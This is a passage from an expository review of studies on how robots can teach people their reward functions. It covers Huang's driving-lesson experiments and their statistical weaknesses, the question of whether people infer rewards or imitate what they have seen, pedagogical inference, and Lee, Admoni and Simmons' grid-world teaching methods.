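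Most of the approximate lessons did little better than the exact lesson, even though they contained more examples. The best one assumed a deterministic Euclidean learner, which discards a candidate θ if the trajectory it predicts is too far from the one the car took. People who saw this lesson scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact lesson (p = 0.025). Huang concludes that accounting for approximate inference helps, but only with a suitable approximation.

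Huang suggests possible reasons for the ranking. People may keep a candidate in mind because its trajectory would have looked similar to the one they saw, whether or not the two earn similar rewards. This would favour Euclidean distance over reward. They may also notice differences within a strategy, such as how much room the car leaves when it merges, which the strategy-based model ignores. Finally, people may find it easier to track which rewards are still possible, as in elimination, than to keep a probability for each one.

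But the best lesson may have worked even if people don't compare distances, because Euclidean lessons had worked on many kinds of learner in the simulations. Huang also checked how well each learner model predicted participants' confidence in the test trajectories. The predictions of all five approximate models correlated only weakly with the average ratings (0.34 to 0.40). The deterministic Euclidean model was therefore at most slightly better than the others at predicting people's answers, even though its lesson taught them best. In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues say that their models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from a robot's behaviour.

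Further simulations suggest another explanation. Huang gave the original lessons to simulated learners who ignored either acceleration or turning. All the lessons became much less effective, and almost none could teach the exact learner. In half of the teaching situations, the car's trajectory was no longer optimal under the true weights for the remaining features, so an exact learner permanently ruled out those weights. The deterministic Euclidean lesson did slightly better than the others, and for learners who ignored acceleration it was the most effective, as it had been for the people in the study. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, because they watched the car on video. They would have noticed it more in a driving simulator that let them feel the car speed up and brake.

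Huang also simulated the opposite mismatch, in which the learner considers a feature that the robot ignores. Teaching worked as well as before, but the test was lenient because it checked only the trade-offs among the shared features, not the weight the learner gave to the extra one. A passenger who wrongly believed that the car's reward function included smooth braking could pass this test and still mispredict the car's behaviour.

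### Comparison with random situations

A robot could also give no lesson and let passengers learn from whatever situations come up. To test this, Huang recruited another 33 people and kept 28 after the attention check. They saw eight randomly drawn situations, as many as in the longest computed lesson. On average, fewer than three of eight random situations fall into the informative classes.

The group that saw the best approximate lesson scored higher than the group that saw random situations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People who saw the exact lesson seemed to do worse than the random group, though they had seen one example instead of eight. The computed lesson did significantly better than random situations only after Huang changed the algorithm to make sure the car showed every strategy.

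It is hard to say how well the random group represents passive learning. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, Huang generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an exact learner would gain from each, and took the middle one. But in the simulations, a random sequence was enough to make the exact learner certain. If this was also true of the middle sequence, at least half of the 1,000 must have tied for first place, and the ranking could not show which of them would help a person most. All 28 people saw the same sequence. The team also recruited them after the main study, so people were not randomly assigned to see either random situations or a computed lesson. Situations drawn evenly from a simulator's list may also not resemble real traffic.

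Comparison with the random group showed that teaching designed for an exact learner can fail badly. The algorithm chose an example that would have been perfect for the learner it modelled, but people did no better with it than with eight situations picked at random.

### How strong the evidence is

The main finding rests on a comparison between the exact lesson and one of the five approximate lessons. The team picked the approximate lesson with the highest scores after testing all five, and did not correct for that choice. The p-value of 0.025 would be fairly good evidence if they had settled on the comparison in advance.

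Testing five lessons gives five chances for one to come out ahead by luck. If there are no real effects, five tests at the usual 0.05 threshold have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) work through the same calculation in *Crisis Ahead?*, a review of the reliability of user studies in human-robot interaction. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. Here it gives 5 × 0.025 = 0.125, which is not significant.

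The Bonferroni correction is a little too strict here, because all five comparisons involve the same group and so are not independent. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several groups with one control, accounts for this. For five comparisons with groups of this size, it requires a t statistic of about 2.5. The p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a t of about 2.3, so the result narrowly misses significance under this test too.

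The simulations had already suggested that Euclidean lessons would be robust, which is an argument for a milder correction. If the team had committed to testing only the two Euclidean lessons, the corrected p-value would have been 0.05, at the threshold, but they had explicitly left open which models would work.

The small groups are another reason for caution. In three of the meta-analyses that Leichtmann and colleagues review, studies averaged between 28 and 48 participants, so 161 is a lot for this field, but splitting them six ways leaves only about 27 per group. With two groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.4, a study this size would detect it only about 30% of the time and would overestimate it whenever it did, which Leichtmann and colleagues call the winner's curse. The p-value of 0.025 implies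 a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, but the real advantage of the best lesson may well be smaller.

The test of the three distances has a separate problem. Huang reports 163 error degrees of freedom for it, which must be fewer than the number of people analysed. But the whole study kept only 161 people, and this test excluded the exact group. With equal groups, the figure should have been about 129. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted some people twice. The design combined two effects with three distances to make six cells, but the strategy-based distance had only one group of participants, which may have been used in both of its cells. That would give about 155 degrees of freedom with equal groups, and exactly 163 if the strategy group had eight more people than the exact group. Counting people twice would make the p-value of 0.07 unreliable, but would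 not affect the comparison between the best lesson and the exact one.

### One reward function and one lesson per model

Every participant learned about the same θ*, so even much larger groups would not have shown whether the result applies to other cars. For a more cautious car, the algorithm would have chosen different examples, and another learner model might have performed best. Each model was also tested with only one lesson, generated with a single value of τ or λ that Huang chose by a rule of thumb. If a lesson happened to suit the six test situations, its model would look good for reasons that have little to do with how people learn. The statistical tests account only for chance in who took part, so they can't rule out that the result depends on the particular reward, lessons and test situations the team used.

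The lessons also differed in length. The exact lesson had one example, so it could show at most one of the six strategies in the test. Huang considered whether the other lessons had done better simply because they were longer, and found almost no correlation (r = 0.03) between the number of examples and a group's average score on each test. Longer lessons were therefore not better overall in this experiment. But the number of examples varied only between groups, which also saw different situations, so the correlation doesn't show how people would have done with a few more examples in the exact lesson. Padding that lesson to the length of the others would have tested its learner model more fairly.

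The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that a robot should not teach people as if they were exact learners. Exact learners would have done equally well with all six lessons, so any real difference between the groups counts against that model. The evidence for the deterministic Euclidean model is much weaker. The experiment also does not show that the best approximate lesson is better than random situations.

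### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants. Huang's thesis adds simulations and new analyses, but its human data come from the original study. Replications are still rare in the field, according to Leichtmann and colleagues. In one of the few they found, a research team doubted its own study of 42 people and ran three larger versions, with 140, 200 and 396 participants. None of the three reproduced most of the original results.

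The closest independent follow-up is *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019). They also chose examples for a modelled learner and tested them on people, but they did not compare exact with approximate inference. One modelled learner inferred a reward function by maximum-entropy IRL. The other learned by imitation, predicting that the agent would act as it had in similar states. In simulations, each learner generally made its best predictions from examples chosen for its own type.

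They then recruited 147 people online and asked them to predict an agent's actions in nine new states. In one task, the agent chose drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient, with the names of the disease, drugs and measurements disguised. People were right 45% of the time after seeing examples chosen for the imitating learner, and 33% of the time after seeing examples chosen for the reward-inferring one. Guessing would have given 25%. Most participants in this task said they had compared the new cases with similar ones in the examples, so the more helpful examples were those that matched how they reasoned. In the other task, an agent moved around a coloured grid, and the two kinds of example led to almost identical accuracy (38% and 37%), compared with 20% for guessing.

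The learner model can therefore matter a good deal for one task and not at all for another, which is a reason not to generalise from the driving study. The drug-task result has some of the same weaknesses as that study, since Lage and colleagues used only one set of examples for each model. The examples also differed in layout, with separate states for the imitation model and short sequences for the others.

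People also did far worse than the simulated learners. On the same test states, simulated learners with matching examples were right 67% to 78% of the time in the drug task and 78% to 100% on the grid. Some participants used different features from the modelled learners. On the grid, for instance, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to tile colours.

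## Whether people infer rewards or copy what they have seen

Some examples in the driving study seem to have made people's predictions worse. Huang and colleagues compared each group's test answers with the lesson it had watched. People tended to do well on a test if their lesson had included the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy, merging ahead, seemed to conclude that the car always merges ahead, and they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

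The scoring penalizes that conclusion heavily. Someone who is sure that the car merges ahead, with a confidence of 4, scores −4 when it merges behind, while someone who guesses scores −2 on average.

The same reward weights make the car merge ahead in some traffic and behind in other traffic, so a passenger who understood the car's reward function could predict both strategies. People may instead remember what the car did in a similar situation and expect it to do the same again. Roboticists call this imitation learning when a machine does it.

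### One-sided examples

To measure the pattern, Huang counts the "helpful" examples in a lesson for each test. If the lesson shows the strategy the car takes in the test, the count is the number of examples of that strategy. If it doesn't, the count is minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. A lesson with three merges ahead and none behind counts as 3 for the merge-ahead test and −3 for the merge-behind test. A lesson with no merging counts as 0 for both. This measure correlated with the groups' average scores at 0.83, whereas the total number of examples barely correlated with them.

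The correlation describes the pattern well but confirms it only weakly, because Huang and colleagues devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data. The reported p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ is also too low. A correlation of 0.83 gives roughly that p-value with 42 data points, six tests for each of seven groups. But the six averages from one group come from the same people, who all watched the same lesson, so those averages are not independent.

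The pattern also doesn't prove that people don't infer rewards, because one-sided examples can mislead even a perfect reward learner. In the earlier mud example, the learner starts out believing that the penalty for crossing a mud tile is 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability. In place B, the robot can save 4 steps by crossing one mud tile. It would cross if the penalty were 1 or 3 and go around if it were 5, so the learner gives crossing a probability of 2/3. The learner then watches the robot take 2 extra steps in place A to avoid a mud tile, and rules out a penalty of 1. This inference is correct, but it makes the learner's prediction for place B worse. The probability of crossing falls to 1/2, although the true penalty is 3 and the robot does cross there.

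Someone who copied the robot's behaviour would make a bigger mistake. After seeing the robot avoid mud in place A, they would assign zero probability to it crossing mud in place B.

The teaching algorithm should prevent such half-finished lessons, because it keeps adding examples as long as they raise the modelled learner's belief in θ*. But if people learn less from each example than the model assumes, they may end up like the learner who has seen only place A. The drop in scores could come from copying, from incomplete reward inference, or from both.

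### Showing every strategy

Whatever the cause, the robot can respond by showing at least one example of every strategy it uses, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. They changed what the robot maximises to

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν · (number of different strategies shown).

The factor ν is 0 as long as new examples noticeably raise the probability of θ*, and 1 after that. The robot therefore teaches the reward as before and then shows the missing strategies. When several situations would show a missing strategy, it picks the one that teaches the modelled learner most.

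The team tested two new lessons. One added coverage to the lesson for the deterministic Euclidean learner, which had worked best in the first study. The other was made without a learner model and consisted of one random situation from each of eight strategy groups, two for each class of situation. The team recruited 63 people, kept 53 after the attention check, and compared them with two earlier groups. One of those groups had seen the deterministic Euclidean lesson without coverage, and the other had seen eight random situations.

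The group that saw the model-based lesson with coverage scored highest of the four, and higher than the group that saw random situations (p = 0.049). The group that saw the random lesson with coverage did not score significantly higher than the group that saw random situations without it (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and the learner model are both useful and work best together.

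The statistics support this only weakly. For the overall effect of coverage, the paper reports F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = 0.07, but an F of 1.82 with these degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.18. A t statistic of 1.82 would give 0.07, so the reported F may be a t value. Huang acknowledges that the p-value of 0.049 is not corrected for multiple comparisons. Doubling it to account for the two comparisons gives 0.098.

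The evidence that the learner model contributes is weaker still. The p-value for one coverage lesson was just below the significance threshold and the p-value for the other was above it, but this does not show that the two lessons differed significantly. The p-values correspond to t statistics of about 2.0 and 1.4, so if the groups were similar in size and spread, the lessons were only about 0.6 standard errors apart, which could easily happen by chance. Once a lesson shows every strategy, the robot may gain little from modelling the learner.

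Besides widening the range of strategies, coverage gave the random lesson more situations from the informative classes. Six of its eight situations came from those classes, compared with fewer than three in an average random lesson. The test had one situation for each strategy in those classes, so everyone who saw a coverage lesson had already watched the car use every strategy they needed to recognise. They could have done well by matching each test situation to an example, without learning how the car weighs safety against speed.

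### Combining the reward with remembered examples

Huang considers several ways people might depart from pure reward inference. They might learn directly what the car does in each kind of situation. They might infer complicated reward functions that differ between kinds of situation and so don't generalise. Or they might reason in two stages, first deciding which strategy the car will use and then which trajectory within that strategy is most likely. Someone reasoning this way who has never seen the car merge behind may not consider that option.

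In the 2019 thesis, Huang tested the idea of direct learning on the confidence ratings from the earlier studies. The model borrows from psychological theories in which people categorise a new object by comparing it with remembered examples, or exemplars. It gives a trajectory ξ in a new situation E the score

Σᵢ g(E, Eᵢ) · h(ξ, ξᵢ),

where Eᵢ and ξᵢ are the situation and trajectory in the i-th example. The first factor, g, is 1 if the two situations belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The second, h, is 0 if the trajectories follow different strategies, and otherwise depends on the Euclidean distance between them. The thesis prints the distance itself for h, which would favour dissimilar trajectories, but Huang explains that closer trajectories are meant to score higher.

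This model correlated with people's average ratings at 0.40, about the same as the reward-inference models, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.40. Huang then built a hybrid that computes both predictions for each trajectory and keeps the smaller. A person who reasons this way expects a trajectory only if it fits both the reward they have inferred and something they remember. The hybrid's correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which reward-inference model it included.

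The hybrid reproduces the puzzling pattern. Suppose a passenger has seen the car merge ahead but never behind. The exemplar score for merging behind is zero, so the hybrid predicts that the passenger will rule it out, however well it fits the inferred reward. If the passenger has seen no merging at all, every merging trajectory scores zero, so they will guess, and do better than a passenger who is certain of the wrong strategy.

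But the same rule prevents the passenger from using what they learned about the car's priorities in one class of situation to predict its behaviour in another. A robot teaches its reward function so that people can make such predictions. Taking the smaller prediction is probably too strict a model of how people combine memory and inference.

Other explanations could also fit these correlations. At the bottom of its range, the hybrid did no better than exemplars alone, and even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variation in ratings. Huang developed the model to explain a pattern in these data and tested it on the same data. The ratings were also group averages, so they could come from a group in which some people infer rewards and others copy, without anyone doing both.

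Huang did not use the hybrid to choose a new lesson, and a model that predicts people better might not teach them better. In the first study, the model that chose the best lesson was hardly better than the others at prediction. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) similarly prove that when a robot learns from people, a model that predicts human behaviour more accurately can lead the robot to worse conclusions about what the human wants.

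### When the reward is hard to work out

People may rely on memory because they can't recover the reward from what they notice. In the earlier simulations, learners who ignored acceleration or turning learned much less from the driving lessons. Even with the correct weights on the remaining features, those who ignored acceleration would have predicted a different strategy from the car's in 21% of the teaching situations, and those who ignored turning would have done so in 14%.

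A passenger who doesn't notice how hard the car accelerates may see it merge behind another vehicle when, from what they know of its priorities, they expect it to merge ahead. Inferring rewards from this would push them towards the wrong weights, but remembering what the car did would still help them in a similar situation. In Huang's simulations, learners who considered an extra feature still learned the shared trade-offs, so they have less reason to rely on memory.

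Caution could have a similar effect. Simulated learners who were more cautious than the robot assumed learned almost nothing about θ*. If people are that cautious, the reward they infer would be little help in a new situation, and a remembered example might be their best guide. Coverage would then help by giving them an example of each strategy to remember. Huang's simulations can't confirm this, because the learners had no memory for examples and the lessons did not include coverage.

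### How people explain their predictions

Group averages can't show whether some people infer the reward while others copy what they have seen. Researchers can look for these differences by asking people how they made their predictions, though people may not describe their reasoning accurately.

Lage and colleagues had participants predict drug treatments and moves on a coloured grid, and at the end of the study asked how they had made their predictions. One researcher classified the answers and a second checked the classification. In the drug task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for similar blood test levels in the examples. Only one person described inferring what the treatments were for. On the grid, 27% described reward inference, such as concluding that the agent was always heading for a blue square, and 15% described imitation. The other answers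 were too vague to classify.

A difference between the tasks could explain this, because predicting behaviour from a reward requires knowing what each action leads to. It is easy to see where a step on a grid leads, but much harder to work out how a disguised drug affects six disguised measurements. Lage and colleagues expected this to make reward inference harder, and they suggest that people may also imitate more when a task is unfamiliar. Driving is closer to the grid, since most people know roughly what happens when a car brakes or speeds up. Not knowing what actions do is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern in the driving study.

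Copying also sometimes works better than inferring rewards. In the simulations, the imitating learner linked each state to similar states and spread the known actions along those links. When each learner saw examples chosen for it, the imitating learner predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the reward-inferring one in the drug task and in a small version of Pac-Man. The reward-inferring learner did better on the grid because it could represent the agent's behaviour exactly, while the imitating learner lacked important information about the layout.

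People in the grid task showed a similar difference. The 20 who described reward inference predicted 66% of moves correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation and 20% for guessing. Which examples they had seen made no difference, even among those who reasoned about rewards. But reward inference may not have caused the higher accuracy. Someone who spots that the agent is heading for blue will predict well and have a clear goal to describe afterwards, while someone who spots nothing may resort to comparing colours.

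Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, collected explanations during the lessons. The 39 participants learned how two robots behave on grids: a taxi that delivers packages, and a robot that can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, from a curriculum developed in earlier grid-world research, but the practice tests varied. A control group of 14 only predicted the robot's path. Another 13 also explained their predictions. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the correct one and explained it.

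The 25 people in the last two groups wrote 363 explanations, which two coders sorted by type. The coders agreed on 78% of the explanations that both coded. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63, which Narayan describes as moderate.

| Most common type of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Costs, rewards and trade-offs | 15 |
| Restating the task or its goal | 4 |
| Describing their own confusion or confidence | 3 |
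| Copying earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

A typical reward-based explanation was that the reward from a green tile would not make up for the detour to reach it. One explanation based on copying was "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." The 15 people who mainly reasoned about rewards generally gave more correct answers and had lower regret than the others, both right after the lesson and a day or so later. The exception was the one person in the "other" category, who did about as well or better.

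Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as reward learners. The evidence suggests that many people can reason this way, but the setting encouraged them to. The demonstrations were chosen to illustrate trade-offs, and people who got a practice test wrong saw the correct path next to their own. Having to give a reason may also lead people to think of one, or to justify a choice they made by copying. The control group wrote no explanations, so its members may have reasoned differently. A group of two is also too small to show how well copying works.

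The study found no support for any of its six hypotheses about the teaching methods. Neither writing explanations nor correcting errors had a significant effect on accuracy, regret, or how either changed by the second test. The methods also didn't significantly affect how useful people found the practice tests or how taxing they found the learning. Narayan estimates that detecting such effects would take at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

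Work on choosing demonstrations still often assumes that people infer rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), for example, describes a method that selects demonstrations according to the user's current belief about the agent's reward. If the user instead copies what they have seen, the method tracks a belief that has little to do with their predictions.

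### Reading the examples as a lesson

People might also react to one-sided examples because they consider that a teacher chose the examples, as the learner that Brown and Niekum built does. If a helpful teacher shows a car merging ahead three times, a viewer may take the lack of a merge behind as evidence that the car never does that, since the teacher would otherwise have included one.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of inference with two equations. Write d for the examples and h for the idea that the teacher wants to convey:

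P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h).

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to h, and α controls how strongly. The learner works out which h would have made a helpful teacher choose those examples. Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, then update the learner and teacher in turn until neither changes.

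In an invented example, a viewer thinks it equally likely that a car always merges ahead, always merges behind, or does each half the time, and then sees two merges ahead. If the viewer thinks the examples are random, the probability of "always ahead" rises from 0.33 to 0.80, because a car that does both would merge ahead twice only a quarter of the time. If the viewer thinks a teacher chose the examples, with α = 1, the two merges are stronger evidence for "always ahead", because a teacher with a car that does both would usually show one merge of each kind. The probability is then 0.88 after one round of this reasoning and 0.91 after two, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

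Shafto and colleagues tested their model with 73 students in a game about hidden rectangles. Students acting as teachers marked points to help someone else guess a rectangle, and they strongly favoured the corners when marking points inside it. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, as the model predicts, but students who picked their own points before guessing did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different points, but it suggests that people take a teacher's choices into account.

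Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues report in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* that instruction limits spontaneous exploration and discovery. A viewer who assumes a one-sided driving lesson is complete might likewise stop considering what else the car could do.

People also behave differently when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked people to cross a grid on which some colours were safe and others cost points. Some participants just did the task, while others knew that another person would watch them to learn which colours were safe. Those teaching took detours over safe colours and went back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. The car in the driving study never exaggerates like this, so a viewer who expects it to teach as a person would may misunderstand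 what it is showing them.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showing 464 of these recorded routes to new observers. They told some observers that the person was trying to show them which colours were safe. This raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14, whether or not the person had really been teaching. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that means an increase to about 73%. It also raised confidence by 3.6 points out of 100. Wrongly believing that someone was teaching therefore did not seem to make observers less accurate, which counts somewhat against the idea that this belief caused the errors in the driving study.

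Milli and Dragan show how it could do harm in the reverse case, where a robot learns from a person. A literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that they are trying to teach. In one example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take an equally good route along the pavement. A literal robot learns little from this, but a pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted to show that grass was allowed would have walked on it, and concludes too readily that grass is forbidden. The viewer who takes a missing merge as proof that the car never merges would make the same mistake.

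Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person never does better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person. By definition, no robot can learn more from a literal person's behaviour than the literal robot does, and the literal robot does at least as well when the person starts teaching. A robot that is unsure whether a person is teaching is therefore safer assuming that they are not. On the human routes from *Showing versus Doing*, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that the pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did.

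The proof does not apply directly to passengers, because they don't make the best possible use of what they see. Viewers who assumed the driving lessons were deliberate teaching were right, but they may have misunderstood the teacher's aim. A human instructor might try to show the full range of the car's behaviour, but the algorithm picked whatever would help a modelled learner identify θ*, and left out any strategy that would not.

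This explanation of the driving results is still a hypothesis, because Huang and colleagues did not vary what participants believed about how the examples had been chosen. The benefit of coverage doesn't settle the question, since showing every strategy would help people who copy, people who infer the reward only partly, and people who expect a representative lesson. A more direct test would give two groups the same one-sided examples and tell only one group that they were chosen at random. If people assume the teacher left a strategy out on purpose, the group told about the random choice should be less likely to rule it out, whereas people who simply copy should do equally badly in both groups.

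## Grid-world robots: tracking and testing what a learner believes

The robot car in the driving study showed passengers examples but didn't test them afterward. It estimated what they had learned only from a learner model, so it couldn't tell when a passenger had drawn the wrong conclusion. Passengers' mistakes in predicting its next move would have shown which trade-offs they had misunderstood. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a robot teacher that asks people to make such predictions. They started in 2021 with an exact learner model and had replaced it with a noisy one by 2024.

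Their robots move around small grids. In the delivery task, which some papers call the taxi task, the robot takes a package to a destination. Every step carries a penalty, mud carries a larger one, and in later versions a recharging station earns a reward. In the skateboard task, the robot heads for a goal and can first fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each later step. This task is harder to predict because the value of the skateboard depends on how far away it is and how far the robot still has to go afterwards. The researchers drew everything as plain coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud or skateboards. They told participants which features affected the reward and left them to work out the weights.

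### Easy examples first

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) builds on Brown and Niekum's set-cover method, which picks a small set of demonstrations that teaches an exact learner everything. These demonstrations tend to show close decisions, such as a detour that is only just worth taking. The team suspected that people would find them hard to learn from without seeing some easier examples first.

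They measured each demonstration by the size of the region of reward weights that would produce it. A demonstration with a smaller region is more informative, and they assumed it would also be harder to understand. In the delivery task, they sorted 25,600 possible demonstrations into six clusters by this measure and drew examples from every other cluster. The lesson began with the demonstrations that had the largest regions and built up gradually to the set-cover examples, which educators call scaffolding. The algorithm also gave priority to grids that had little irrelevant mud and looked like the previous grid, so that a single new mud patch might be the only visible reason for a change of route.

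The same measure can predict how hard a test will be. If many different weights lead to the correct path, a rough understanding is enough to find it. These predictions held up well in two online experiments with 162 people in total. Participants drew the correct path in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones, and their confidence fell as the tests got harder.

The lessons themselves worked less well. In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task with low, medium or maximum information. An exact learner would have done best with the maximum, but the three groups scored 67%, 65% and 61% respectively. The difference was not significant, and with 18 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, scores fell as information rose, the opposite of what the exact model predicts. People also tended to rate lessons as less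 informative when the exact model measured them as more informative.

In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. Lessons that went from easy to hard worked no better than the same lessons in reverse. Neither order did better overall than a lesson with only highly informative demonstrations. That lesson led to higher scores on the hard tests (46%, against 34% for the easy-to-hard order). Choosing uncluttered, similar-looking grids raised scores on hard tests from 31% to 45%, but had no significant effect overall.

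People did best on tests that resembled what they had just watched, which suggests that some of them were copying. But two coders classed more of their written comments as reward inference (25 and 27) than as imitation (7 and 9). On average, the coders saw reward inference in 32% of the comments from the first experiment and 68% of those from the second, where people had seen more demonstrations. People may therefore copy more when they have seen few examples. The comments were optional, though, and the tutorials had explained that the score was a weighted sum of features, which may have encouraged people to think about weights.

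### Comparing with what the person expects

Lee and colleagues blamed the disappointing result partly on the comparisons their algorithm made. A demonstration is informative only relative to other paths the robot could have taken, and the algorithm compared its demonstrations with paths that nobody would think of.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a muddy route to illustrate the problem. The robot's true weights are −1 for a step and −3 for mud. It first takes two extra steps to avoid mud, and the person learns that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. In the next grid, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. Someone who thinks the penalty is very large expects the robot to go around, and learns that it is smaller than they thought when the robot goes straight through.

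Standard IRL leaves out this comparison because it generates alternatives by changing one action on the robot's path and then following the robot's own optimal policy. In the second grid, one such alternative avoids mud at first and crosses it later. No reward function of this kind would lead a robot to take that path, and the person had instead expected a path that avoids mud throughout. An algorithm that relies on such alternatives can underrate a demonstration by leaving out what the person expected, or overrate it by counting comparisons that the person never makes.

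The 2022 method starts from the person's possible beliefs instead. Suppose the person believes the weights are θ′ and therefore expects the path ξ′, but the robot takes ξ. If the robot is acting optimally, its true weights must satisfy

θ·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0.

This is a half-space constraint like the ones an exact learner uses, but it comes from a path that someone might expect. The belief θ′ violates this constraint unless the two paths tie, because ξ′ is the best path under θ′. Each surprise therefore rules out the belief that caused it, along with every other set of weights on the same side of the boundary. In the muddy example, it rules out any mud penalty greater than the penalty for four steps.

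To plan a lesson, the robot samples weights from the region that fits everything the person has seen. For every available demonstration, it works out what a person with each of those weights would expect and collects the resulting constraints. It shows the demonstration that shrinks the region by the largest factor, then samples again from what is left. Unlike the 2021 algorithm, which treated a repeated demonstration as equally informative as the first, the new one would assign no value to a repeat, because it still assumed an exact learner.

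The team tested this on 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. Half saw lessons based on expected paths, and the other half saw lessons based on one-action changes. Within each half, some lessons introduced features gradually, for example comparing mud with steps before bringing in the recharging station. For each task, all the lessons would have left an exact learner equally well informed. Each participant learned three tasks (delivery, skateboard and one with two kinds of tile that reduce the reward) and took six tests on each.

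Overall, the new comparisons made no significant difference (p = 0.49). They raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. People also rated these lessons as taking more effort and rewatched the demonstrations slightly more often. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect by itself.

The loss on easy tests came from the group that saw the surprising demonstrations without a gradual introduction. It scored 75%, while the other three groups scored between 88% and 91%. A learner may cope with surprises if they concern only one trade-off at a time. But the researchers had also chosen some less informative demonstrations for the low-scoring group in two of the tasks, to make all the lessons equally long, and this may have contributed.

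Task difficulty also mattered. In a later analysis for the doctoral thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) found that both effects on test scores were significant only in the skateboard task. There, the new comparisons raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered scores on easy tests from 77% to 59%. Lee suggests that people may have remembered the later, harder demonstrations and reproduced them. The robot, which could not detect whether people had understood the early demonstrations, may also have moved on too soon.

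### A belief made of particles

The exact learner model can't handle wrong answers, so a robot that tests people during the lesson needs a different one. Suppose the robot has shown that the penalty for crossing mud is smaller than the penalty for four steps, and the person then takes a four-step detour around mud in a test. Their answer implies that the mud penalty is larger. These constraints lie on opposite sides of the same boundary, so no weights satisfy both.

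*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) replaces the exact learner with a particle filter. Each particle is one reward function that the person might have in mind, and its weight is the probability that they have that one in mind. We call this probability the particle's share to avoid confusion with reward weights.

The filter scales every θ to length 1, so with three features the particles lie on the surface of a sphere. The scale of the weights therefore does not affect this learner, unlike the reward-based learners in the driving study. The particles initially cover the half of the sphere where each step lowers the reward, since people tend to assume that a robot prefers short routes.

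A demonstration then adds one or more half-space constraints. Let u be the direction at right angles to a constraint's boundary, pointing towards the side that fits the demonstration. The filter multiplies each particle's share by

1 if u·θ ≥ 0, and exp(κ u·θ) if u·θ < 0,

and rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. All the particles on the consistent side are treated alike. On the other side, the share falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell curve adapted to a sphere. The parameter κ controls how steep the fall is. Lee and colleagues set it to 2. Since u·θ is never below −1, a single constraint can't reduce a particle's share by more than a factor of exp(−2), or 0.14, before rescaling. No reward is ever eliminated.

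In the earlier mud example, the robot goes around the mud in place A and through it in place B. This example shows how cautious this learner is. The last column adds a test in which the person wrongly predicts that the robot will go around the mud in place B.

| Penalty for mud | At the start | After place A | After place B | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
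| 3 (true) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

After the two demonstrations, this learner gives the true penalty a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the probabilistic reward-based learner. Place B has little effect on the probability of a penalty of 5 because the weights for that penalty, once scaled to length 1, point in almost the same direction as the boundary. Larger patches of mud would not help this learner, because doubling both the mud and the detour does not move the boundary.

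After the wrong answer, the robot's best guess is that the person thinks the penalty for mud is 5. The answer is evidence about what the person believes, so it can move the estimate away from the true reward. Correcting the person then adds a constraint in the opposite direction, and the estimate moves back.

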